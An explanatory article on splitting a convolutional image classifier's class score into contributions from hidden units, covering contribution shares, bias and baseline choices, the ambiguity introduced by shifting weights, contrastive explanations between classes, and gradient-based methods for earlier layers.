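# Splitting a convolutional network's class score into the contributions of its hidden units

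## Convolutional classifiers, hidden units and class scores

A convolutional neural network is a kind of computer program for recognising images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using weights adjusted during training on labelled images. A network that classifies images gives each class on a fixed list (such as "living room", "crosswalk" and "airport") a number, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. In many designs, the last step computes this score by adding up contributions from several hundred internal detectors, called hidden units, so one can calculate how much each unit contributed. If a person can also name what the units detect, the sum begins to resemble an explanation, for example that the network chose "living room" because the units for sofas, tables and walls added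 a lot to its score.

In *Adaptive Activation Thresholding* (2019), Sun, Ravi and Singh reported that after a change to the training procedure, fewer than five named units could explain about 98% of a prediction. The usefulness of such a figure depends on what a unit is, what the score measures and what it means for a few units to be enough.

### One image through ResNet-18

ResNet-18 is the smallest of the networks that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presented for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters, each a small block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products to get one number for that patch. It then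 moves the filter two pixels and repeats. Each of the 64 filters produces its own 112 by 112 grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter's weights.

The network then rescales the maps and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. (Without such a step, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.) A pooling step keeps only the largest number in each small window, which reduces the maps to 56 by 56. Sixteen more convolutional layers follow in four groups. The maps shrink from 56 positions a side in the first group to 28, 14 and 7 in the next three, while their number grows from 64 to 128, 256 and 512. Each filter in these layers spans all the maps of the layer below, so a filter in the last layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights.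 The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts the first convolution, these sixteen and a final linear layer as the eighteen layers in the network's name.

The network is called residual because a shortcut around each pair of convolutional layers adds the pair's input to its output, channel by channel. The ReLU comes after the addition, so activations in the last hidden layer are never negative. The shortcut also means that each feature map in that layer combines the output of its own filter with the previous block's output in the same channel.

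Early layers tend to pick out edges, blobs and changes of contrast, middle layers pick out textures and repeated stripes, and the deepest layers hold whatever best separates the classes, according to *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026). The paper also notes that typically no single filter matches a single human concept, and that the evidence is spread over many channels. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, describe high-layer units that detect dog heads or bicycle wheels. Networks probably differ a good deal in how closely their units match human concepts. Olah and colleagues, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why.

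### Why a unit is a channel

ResNet-18's final convolutional layer outputs 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 25,088 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures such a layer as a cube in which two dimensions give the position in the image and the third gives the channel, meaning the detector that produced the number. A whole channel is usually treated as one unit, though each cell of the cube could be too.

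A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. The 49 numbers in a feature map are therefore readings from one detector in 49 places, and if the detector responds to wheels at the top left, it also responds to wheels at the bottom right. The final linear layer receives only one number per channel and has one weight per channel for each class, so it does not distinguish between positions. 512 channels are also easier to inspect than 25,088 separate activations, although Olah and colleagues found that even hundreds of channels can overwhelm a reader. Treating each channel as a single unit loses location, which has to be recovered from the feature map.

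Papers use "neuron", "filter", "feature" or "node" for much the same thing as "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input. This definition includes channels, weighted combinations of channels (directions), and the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites activations in terms of a large learned dictionary.

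### From feature maps to a class score

Global average pooling turns each feature map into one number by averaging over its positions. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed it in *Network In Network* (2013) to replace the large fully connected layers then used at the end of classifiers, because those layers were prone to overfitting. Averaging has no weights to train, and it makes the result less sensitive to an object's position in the image.

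Suppose a unit has activation 3.5 at seven of its 49 positions and zero at the rest. Its pooled activation is 7 × 3.5 / 49 = 0.5. The pooled activation would also be 0.5 if the unit had activation 24.5 at one position and zero at the rest, or 0.5 at every position. The layer that computes the class scores receives the same input from the unit in all three cases.

That layer is the decision layer. Write *a<sub>k</sub>* for the pooled activation of unit *k*, *w<sub>k,c</sub>* for the weight that connects unit *k* to class *c*, and *b<sub>c</sub>* for a constant, the bias, that belongs to the class. The class score is then

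*s<sub>c</sub>* = *w*<sub>1,c</sub> *a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2,c</sub> *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>512,c</sub> *a*<sub>512</sub> + *b<sub>c</sub>*

With 1,000 classes, the layer has 512,000 weights. Conventions differ slightly between papers. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pool by summing over positions instead of averaging, which changes the pooled value only by a constant factor that the weights can absorb. They also set the bias to zero because, they say, it has little or no effect on accuracy.

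Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that *p<sub>c</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*). Three classes with scores 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the second score rises from 3 to 6, the first class's probability falls to about 0.27, even though its score is still 5 and every unit still adds the same amount to it. People who want to divide a prediction among hidden units therefore usually divide the score, because it is a sum and the probability is not. The resulting explanation covers only the evidence for one class, and a class with a high score may not be the one the network predicts.

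### Where, what and how much

A heatmap shows which part of a picture mattered to a network's answer but little else, as Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. For a photograph that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker, the heatmap highlighted the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether colour or shape had mattered, and heatmaps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body. When Achtibat and colleagues split the score by channel, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, which they could place on the bird's torso.

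To find out what a unit responds to in general, a researcher runs many images through the network, collects those that activate the unit most and looks for what they have in common. The result describes the unit's behavior over a whole dataset, whether or not the unit contributed to a given prediction.

A unit's contribution is how much it added to a class score on a given image. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use a distinction from neuroscience to separate this contribution from the unit's response. A unit's receptive field is what drives it, its projective field is its effect on the output, and its contribution combines the two. A unit can be highly active and still lower a class's score, and its activation map would not show this.

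### One image or a whole class

The weights alone show which units matter most to a class, but explaining the score for a particular image also requires the units' activations. Zhou and colleagues ranked a network's units by their weight for each class. Units for sofa, table and fireplace ranked near the top for "living room", and units for dog face and body fur did so for "Lakeland terrier". In a photograph of a living room without a fireplace, the fireplace unit still has a large weight but little or no activation, so it adds almost nothing to the class score.

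Class weights are also easy to misread. Sun and colleagues give a toy network with three units and two classes, in which ordinary training has produced these scores:

- TV = 0.8 × screen + 0.4 × remote control − 0.2 × keyboard
- laptop = 1.4 × keyboard − 0.2 × screen − 0.2 × remote control

The screen unit has a negative weight for "laptop", even though laptops have screens, because training pushes the weights of rival classes apart, which helps the network tell laptops from televisions. If the screen and keyboard units both have activation 1, "laptop" scores 1.2 and "TV" scores 0.6. If the keyboard is hidden, "laptop" falls to −0.2 and "TV" rises to 0.8, so the network misclassifies the laptop as a TV. The weights are the same in both cases, so only an explanation of the single image shows what went wrong in the second.

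The same method can help explain real errors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examines a picture of gardening that a classifier had labelled "cutting vegetables". One of the units that contributed most to the wrong label was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

The methods behind such explanations were developed over about four years. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues described the class activation map at the end of 2015 and presented it in 2016. It is a heatmap that shows where the evidence for a class lies in an image. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues named units automatically by comparing them with a densely labelled set of images. The extended version by Zhou, Bau and colleagues briefly ranks the named units by what each added to one prediction, and in 2018 Olah and colleagues did something similar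 with pictures instead of words. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, explicitly aimed to combine heatmaps with names. Its opening example divides the score for "topiary garden" into hedge (21%), palm (8%), tail (7%) and several smaller items, leaving a 46% residual that no concept covers. A year later, Sun, Ravi and Singh aimed to shrink that residual by changing how the network trains.

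### Ablation

Researchers ablate a unit by setting its activation to zero and measuring what changes. Sometimes they use its average value instead, because a unit that is nearly always active may never have been at zero during training. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, and measured accuracy on images not used in training. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". The overall drop was small because a 15-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.04 points.

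Earlier ablation work found that units which respond selectively to one class matter no more to overall accuracy than others, and concluded that studying such units may mislead. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding but rejected the conclusion. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing units at random made a negligible difference. This is good evidence that classes depend on small groups of units, though the measure is coarse. Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes, so removing a unit that supplies a large part of a class's score may not affect accuracy if the class still scores highest.

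### Three meanings of "sparse"

Something is sparse when most of its entries are zero or close to it. Papers in this field call networks sparse on account of their weights, their activations or their contributions, and the three can come apart. Take four units, one class and one image:

| Unit | Weight for the class | Activation on the image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
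| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| D | −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.15 |

No weight is zero and every unit is active, yet unit A contributes 6.0 of the total 6.2. The Hoyer index measures this concentration on a scale from 0, when all entries are the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. It is about 0.31 for the activations here and 0.92 for the contributions. Melander and colleagues computed the index for ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as ResNet-18, on 50,000 ImageNet images. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer they examined, and grew sparser towards the output.

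The number of nonzero weights is fixed for each class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) cut the decision layer of an ImageNet classifier from 2,048 features per class to about 20 with a small loss of accuracy. The number of active units depends only on the image. If every nonzero activation counts as active, this number is hard to keep small after average pooling, because a pooled activation is zero only if all the positions in the map are. The number of large contributions depends on both the image and the class. Having few nonzero weights or few active units limits how many contributions can differ from zero, but the table shows that a handful of contributions can dominate even when neither condition holds. The next image of the same class may then depend on a different handful, so a short list for each image does not amount to a short description of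 the class.

Short lists for each class do not add up to a small vocabulary either. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) found that sparse weights barely reduced the total number of concepts in use, because most concepts were still used by at least one class, so it added a separate penalty on the number of concepts used for each image. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, limited the vocabulary directly. Their networks use five features for each class and 50 in all, so someone checking the names of the units has 50 to look at. On four benchmark datasets, these networks kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a baseline with 2,048 features.

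## The contribution of a unit in the last hidden layer

In compact form, the class score is

*s<sub>c</sub>* = *b<sub>c</sub>* + Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*

The contribution of unit *k* to class *c* on a given image is its term in this sum, *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*. The contribution share is the contribution divided by the class score, *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>* / *s<sub>c</sub>*. Sun and colleagues call this share the "contribution score" and print it above each unit in their explanations. Their figure of about 98% appears to be a total of such shares.

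Take a network with four units in its last hidden layer, two classes and no biases. On one image it produces these numbers:

| Unit | Activation | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Share of A | Weight for B | Contribution to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 61% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 36% | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −6% | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
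| 4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 3.3 | 100% | | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Unit 4 has the highest activation but contributes only 0.3 to A, because its weight is small. Unit 3 is also active, but it lowers A's score. Activations alone therefore don't show how much each unit contributes, and neither do the weights alone, because they are the same for every image.

Because the layer is linear, setting a unit to zero lowers the class score by exactly the unit's contribution, whatever the other activations are. This is not generally true in earlier layers, which are followed by nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Whether the prediction changes depends on the unit's contributions to both classes. Without unit 1, A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.3, so the network still predicts A. Without unit 2, A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.4, so the prediction changes to B, even though unit 2 contributes less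 to A than unit 1 does. Unit 1 contributes almost equally to both classes and adds only 0.2 to A's lead over B. Unit 2 adds 1.5, which is more than the whole lead of 1.2, and unit 3 reduces the lead.

*Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) approximates a network's score for a class by a weighted sum of concept detectors. The paper uses the score before softmax because the scores of other classes do not affect that score. For the same reason, the unit that contributes most to a class's score may do little to separate that class from its rivals.

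### When contributions cancel

A share is easy to read when most contributions are positive and the score is well above zero. Suppose that unit 3, which has a negative weight for A, becomes more active while everything else stays the same:

| Activation of unit 3 | Score for A | Share of unit 1 | Share of unit 2 | Share of unit 3 | Share of unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 61% | 36% | −6% | 9% |
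| 5.0 | 1.5 | 133% | 80% | −133% | 20% |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 2,000% | 1,200% | −3,400% | 300% |
| 9.0 | −0.1 | −2,000% | −1,200% | 3,600% | −300% |

Unit 1 contributes 2.0 in every row. Its share rises above 100% as the score shrinks, and becomes negative when the score falls below zero. In the last row, the only unit with a positive share is the one that lowered the score. The shares still add up to 100% in every row, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual percentages are meaningful.

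Another option is to divide each contribution by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. In the original example that sum is 3.7, and unit 1's share is 54%. With unit 3 at 8.5, the sum is 6.9 and unit 1's share is 29%. These percentages never exceed 100% and always have the same sign as the contribution, but they no longer add up to 100%. The safest choice is to report the contributions themselves, with the score next to them.

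### The bias and the baseline

The bias isn't part of any unit's contribution, and papers treat it differently. Sun and colleagues define the score without one. Zhou and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition*, keep it as a separate term alongside the concepts and the residual. If class A had a bias of 0.7, its score would be 4.0, and unit 1's share would be 50% of the full score or 61% of the part that comes from the units. The bias can also change which class wins. If A had no bias and B had one of 1.5, B would win by 3.6 to 3.3 with every unit's contribution unchanged, so an explanation that lists only units would miss the reason for the prediction.

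How much of the score counts as bias depends on what one compares the activations with. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that if one adds a constant to a network's inputs, a change to the first layer's biases can cancel it, so that the outputs stay the same. The same algebra works in the decision layer. Choose a baseline activation *m<sub>k</sub>* for each unit and write

*s<sub>c</sub>* = (*b<sub>c</sub>* + Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *m<sub>k</sub>*) + Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k,c</sub>* (*a<sub>k</sub>* − *m<sub>k</sub>*)

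The bracket at the front is the score at the baseline, and the terms after it are contributions relative to the baseline. With a baseline of zero, these are the ordinary contributions. Suppose the four units have average activations of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 over many images. With these averages as the baseline, A has a baseline score of 2.0, and the units contribute 0.5, 0.8, 0 and 0, for the same total of 3.3. Unit 2 now contributes more than unit 1, and unit 4 contributes nothing because its activation on this image equals its average.

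A unit's contribution is the amount the class score would fall if the unit's activation were changed to a baseline value, either zero or its average over images. Both choices are complete, meaning that the contributions and the baseline score add up to the class score. Zero is the usual choice and has the advantage that it is the lowest value a unit can take after ReLU. But pooled activations are seldom exactly zero, and a unit that is about equally active on all images acts much like a bias. The average is therefore probably the better baseline for explaining what is special about one image.

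### Different contributions, same probabilities

A more serious problem is that the probabilities do not determine the contributions. Take any list of numbers *v<sub>k</sub>*, one for each unit, and add it to the weights of every class. The score of class *c* becomes *s<sub>c</sub>* + *t*, where *t* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *v<sub>k</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*. The amount *t* varies from image to image, but on any one image it is the same for all classes. Softmax then gives

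exp(*s<sub>c</sub>* + *t*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* + *t*) = *e<sup>t</sup>* exp(*s<sub>c</sub>*) / (*e<sup>t</sup>* Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)) = *p<sub>c</sub>*

so every probability on every image stays as it was. The contribution of unit *k*, however, has changed from *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>* to (*w<sub>k,c</sub>* + *v<sub>k</sub>*) *a<sub>k</sub>*. It differs for every active unit whose *v<sub>k</sub>* is not zero.

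If we subtract 1 from unit 1's weight for both classes in the example, its weight for A becomes 0, so its contribution to A falls from 2.0 to 0 and its share from 61% to 0%. A now scores 1.3 and B scores 0.1, but A's lead is still 1.2 and its probability is still 0.77. We could even subtract class A's weights from the weights of both classes. A would then score zero on every image and no unit would contribute to it, but the network's predictions would stay the same.

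Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), use this argument against explaining one class at a time. Oh and Noh, in *Beyond Softmax* (2025), prove it for the design described here, average pooling followed by a linear layer with biases, and point out that a shift can turn positive contributions negative. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), show that one can add any function of the image to all the scores, not only an amount that comes from the decision layer, and conclude that individual scores are "meaningless on their own".

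Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, an older network trained on ImageNet. They increased every class score by ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by how strongly the class score depends on them. For pictures of a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, the altered network's heatmaps highlighted the top left corner. The network's probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them did not change.

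Lerma and Lucas altered their network on purpose, whereas ordinary training leaves the sum of a unit's weights over the classes at its starting value. For one training image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to *w<sub>k,c</sub>* is *a<sub>k</sub>* (*p<sub>c</sub>* − *y<sub>c</sub>*), where *y<sub>c</sub>* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the *y<sub>c</sub>* each add up to 1, so a unit's gradients add up to zero over the classes. The training images therefore do not affect the part of a unit's weights that all classes share. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has exactly one such conserved sum for each unit.

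*Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes the conserved sum of a unit's weights over the classes decay exponentially to zero. When the sum is zero and there are 1,000 classes, a unit's contribution to one class is 999/1,000 of the amount by which it favours that class over the average of the others. So in a network trained for long enough with weight decay, a plain contribution is very nearly a comparison with the average class. This may be why plain contributions often look sensible, even though they could take almost any value without changing the probabilities.

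The networks that Sun and colleagues train are a partial exception to the proof, because they add up only the few largest contributions to each class. Shifting the weights can change which contributions are largest, and this may change the probabilities.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

The usual reply is to explain a difference between class scores. The contribution of unit *k* to A's lead over B is

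(*w<sub>k,A</sub>* − *w<sub>k,B</sub>*) *a<sub>k</sub>*

These contrastive contributions are the same for every shifted version of the weights, because a *v<sub>k</sub>* added to both weights cancels in the subtraction. In the example they are 0.2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0, as in the last column of the first table. Since *s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>* is the logarithm of *p<sub>A</sub>* / *p<sub>B</sub>*, each contribution corresponds to a factor multiplying that ratio. The lead of 1.2 makes A about 3.3 times as probable as B. Unit 2 multiplies the ratio by about 4.5, unit 1 by 1.2 and unit 3 by 0.6, while unit 4 does not change it.

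The idea of explaining an outcome by contrasting it with an alternative comes from the study of how people explain things. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the terms "fact", for what happened, and "foil", for the alternative, from work published by Lipton in 1990. In its example, Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty, which explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the distinction to text classifiers by subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's. This removes any pattern of activations that supports both classes equally. If a classifier decides that a biography describes a dentist, the evidence that separates dentists from accountants may not separate them from surgeons.

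*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a picture of a train as an example. Both the passenger car and the locomotive count in favour of the class "passenger car" when only that class's score is explained. If the explanation instead compares the class with competing classes, the locomotive counts against "passenger car" because it is evidence for the class "locomotive".

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied the same effect in a ResNet-50. They extracted ten concept directions (weighted combinations of units) for "beagle" from the last hidden layer and measured how much each added to beagle's lead over another breed, with zero as the baseline. Against English foxhound, which the network often confuses with beagle, several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. Against Rhodesian ridgeback, which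 it confuses with beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured beagle. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the lead more than removing two at random. Ranking concepts by their effect on the lead also worked better than ranking them for one class alone, most clearly for concepts that favoured the rival. The ten directions reproduce the activations only approximately, and Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions.

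They also split each contrastive contribution into its effect on the target's score and its effect on the rival's, to recognise shared evidence. This brings back the original problem, because shifting both classes' weights by the same amount changes both effects but not their difference. For example, unit 1's 0.2 splits into 2.0 for A minus 1.8 for B, which looks like strong shared evidence. After subtracting 1 from both weights, it splits into 0 for A minus −0.2 for B, so the shared evidence disappears.

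*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" in another sense, to mean a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. If we treat the units in the example as concepts, unit 2 alone is such a set. The method finds what the prediction depends on, but does not divide the score into contributions.

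### Choosing the rival class

With more than two classes, the answer depends on the rival. Add a class C with weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which scores 1.8 on the same image. Unit 2 supplied most of A's lead over B, but unit 1 supplies most of its lead over C (1.8, against 0.15 for unit 2). There are several ways to get a single list for A:

| A compared with | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
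|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival (B) | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Average of B and C | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.48 | 0 | 1.35 |
| B and C, weighted by probability | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.48 | 0 | 1.33 |

The shift affects none of the three comparisons, but they give different answers about which unit matters most. Comparing with the strongest rival ignores every other class, while comparing with the average gives very unlikely classes as much weight as close rivals. Wang and Wang propose the weighted version, which weights each rival in proportion to its probability (here the weights are 0.57 for B and 0.43 for C). They show that for gradient-based methods this is equivalent, up to a scale factor, to explaining the probability instead of the score. When a unit's activation rises slightly, the probability of A changes by *p<sub>A</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*) times the difference between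 the change in A's score and the weighted average change in its rivals' scores.

The drawback is that the total no longer has such a simple meaning. The weighted contributions add up to 1.33, but the logarithm of the odds for A against all other classes together is 0.65. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) includes the option of computing this logarithm by subtracting the log-sum-exp of the rivals' scores (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) from A's score. The result is not linear in the activations, so there is no single obvious way to divide it among the units.

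Wang and Wang compared the options on nine networks by slightly changing the pixels of ImageNet pictures in the direction given by each explanation. Changes based on the weighted version raised probability and accuracy most, whereas changes in the plain score did not correlate with changes in either. In another test, they took bird pictures with two plausible species and blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as favouring the second species. The probability of the second species relative to the first rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with plain heatmaps and to 0.78 with weighted ones.

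Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with their own code. They had to correct an equation and could not get heatmaps that looked like the originals, but their numerical results were similar, with the second species' probability rising from 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.76. They also confirmed that comparing with the average class gives almost the same result as explaining the plain score, as expected if weight decay had centred the weights. The results are good evidence that plain scores and probabilities need different explanations, but weaker evidence that the weighted version is the best explanation, because the tests measure probability, which is what that version explains. The results also concern pixels and regions, not lists of units.

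A list of units is usually easier to interpret when it compares the class with one named rival rather than a mixture of classes. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) similarly uses heatmaps that compare a class with one rival. The choice of rival should still have a reason. The runner-up is a natural choice when the decision is close, and the correct class is a natural choice when the network makes an error.

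Oh and Noh change the network instead. They keep its softmax layer for predictions and train a second layer beside it that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Adding a constant to all of the second layer's scores would change its decisions, whereas it leaves softmax predictions unchanged. On bird pictures with ResNet-50, blanking out the regions that a heatmap left dark lowered the network's confidence by 44% on average without the new layer and by 14% with it. The gains were uneven, and for one network on car pictures the drop grew from 31% to 44%. The contributions are also computed from the new layer's weights, which did not make the prediction.

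### The choice of units

Contrastive contributions remove the ambiguity in the weights, but they still depend on which quantities count as units. If we replace units 1 and 2 with their sum, 3.5, and their difference, 0.5, new weights of 0.9 and 0.1 keep class A's score the same. But the contributions to that score change from 2.0 and 1.2 to 3.15 and 0.05, and the contributions to A's lead over B change from 0.2 and 1.5 to about 1.93 and −0.23. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked such changes numerically on a random layer with 32 units and ten classes. In 100 random remixes of the units, each combined with a shift of the weights, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, which is rounding error.

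One reason to prefer the original channels is that ReLU acts on each of them separately. A difference between two channels can be negative, so it could not be the output of a ReLU. Channels are therefore the natural parts of the computation, though not necessarily ones a person would recognise.

Once the units and the rival class are fixed, the contributions to the difference in scores are exact, and anyone can check them by setting units to zero. But calculating them doesn't require knowing what a unit detects. If unit 2 responds to wheels in some pictures and to clock faces in others, an activation of 1.5 adds 1.2 to A's score in both cases, so labeling the unit "wheel" requires separate evidence.

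## Contributions of units in earlier layers

A unit in the last hidden layer has one weight for each class, so its contribution to a class score is its activation times the weight for that class. A unit in an earlier layer has no such weight, because its activation passes through later convolutions and ReLUs before it reaches the class score. Its effect on the score therefore depends on the activations of other units.

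When the contributions of units in earlier layers are measured by ablation, they may not add up to the score. Suppose two units have activations *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and a single ReLU turns them into a score, *y* = max(0, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 1). When both activations are 1, the score is 1. Setting either unit to zero lowers the score to 0, so each unit contributes 1 by ablation, and the contributions add up to 2.

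Redundant units cause the opposite problem. If *y* = min(1, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>), the score is again 1 when both activations are 1, but removing either unit changes nothing. Ablation then credits both units with zero, even though removing both would bring the score down to 0. Four ways of crediting the units give these results:

| Method | max(0, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 1) | Total | min(1, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>) | Total |
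|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

All of these numbers are correct. The ablation figures give the effect of removing one unit while keeping the other, and the halves divide the score between the two units. In the last hidden layer, a unit's ablation effect equals its share of the score, so the question did not come up there.

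### Activation times gradient

The nearest equivalent of weight times activation replaces the weight with the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the unit's activation changes slightly and the rest of the layer stays the same:

*C<sub>j</sub>* = *h<sub>j</sub>* · ∂*y*/∂*h<sub>j</sub>*

A channel has one activation per position, so its contribution is the sum of these products over its feature map. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the weight divided by the number of positions, so the formula gives the same contribution as before. One forward pass and one backward pass give the products for every unit.

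The method assumes that the score would keep changing at the same rate while the activation fell all the way to zero. In a network whose nonlinear steps are all ReLUs, the score near any given image is a linear function of a layer's activations, plus a constant *c* that collects the biases of the later layers. The products therefore add up to *y* − *c*, not to *y*. In the first example *c* is −1, which is why the total is 2. (B-cos networks, a design that leaves out biases, avoid this gap.)

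*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that the product can exceed the score. In an example close to the paper's, *y* = max(0, *h* − 1) and *h* is 1.1, so the score is 0.1 but the only unit gets a contribution of 1.1. The product can also be zero when a later step is saturated, meaning that the step has reached a ceiling and no longer responds to small changes. This is why the redundant units in the table get zero.

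### Integrated gradients and conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose to follow the score while the image fades in from a baseline image, usually a black one. If *x* is the image and *x*′ the baseline, the mixtures along the way are *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), with α rising from 0 to 1. At each small step, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that point, and then adds up the products:

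*C<sub>j</sub>* = ∫ (∂*y*/∂*h<sub>j</sub>*) (d*h<sub>j</sub>*/dα) dα

This quantity is called conductance. It extends integrated gradients, an earlier method for crediting pixels, to hidden units. In the first example, if both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the ReLU is off for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and on for the second half, where the gradient is 1. Each unit therefore gets 0.5.

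The original formula added up a separate term for every pixel, and the software for it was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one test to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that the separate terms are unnecessary, because by the chain rule the effects of all the pixels on a unit add up to the unit's own change along the path, as in the formula above. With *n* steps, the calculation takes about *n* forward and backward passes, however many units the layer has.

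The chain rule also gives completeness. At every point on the path, the units' terms add up to the change in the score, so over the whole path they add up to *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*′), the score minus the baseline's score. This equals the score only when the baseline's score is zero. Suppose the black image already gives both units in the first example an activation of 0.8. The black image's score is then 0.6, and each unit contributes 0.2, so the total is 0.4 although the score is 1. Melander and colleagues write in their main text that the contributions sum to the output, but the derivation in their supplement correctly gives the difference from the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues motivate the method by saying that the output for the baseline is near zero. That is plausible for a probability, but their image experiments use the score before softmax, which need not be near zero for a black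 image. An explanation that uses these contributions should therefore list the baseline's score separately.

Completeness also requires that everything the score depends on passes through the chosen layer. The shortcuts in a residual network carry information around the layers inside a block, so the contributions of units inside the block leave out whatever the shortcut carries. The outputs of whole blocks do not have this problem.

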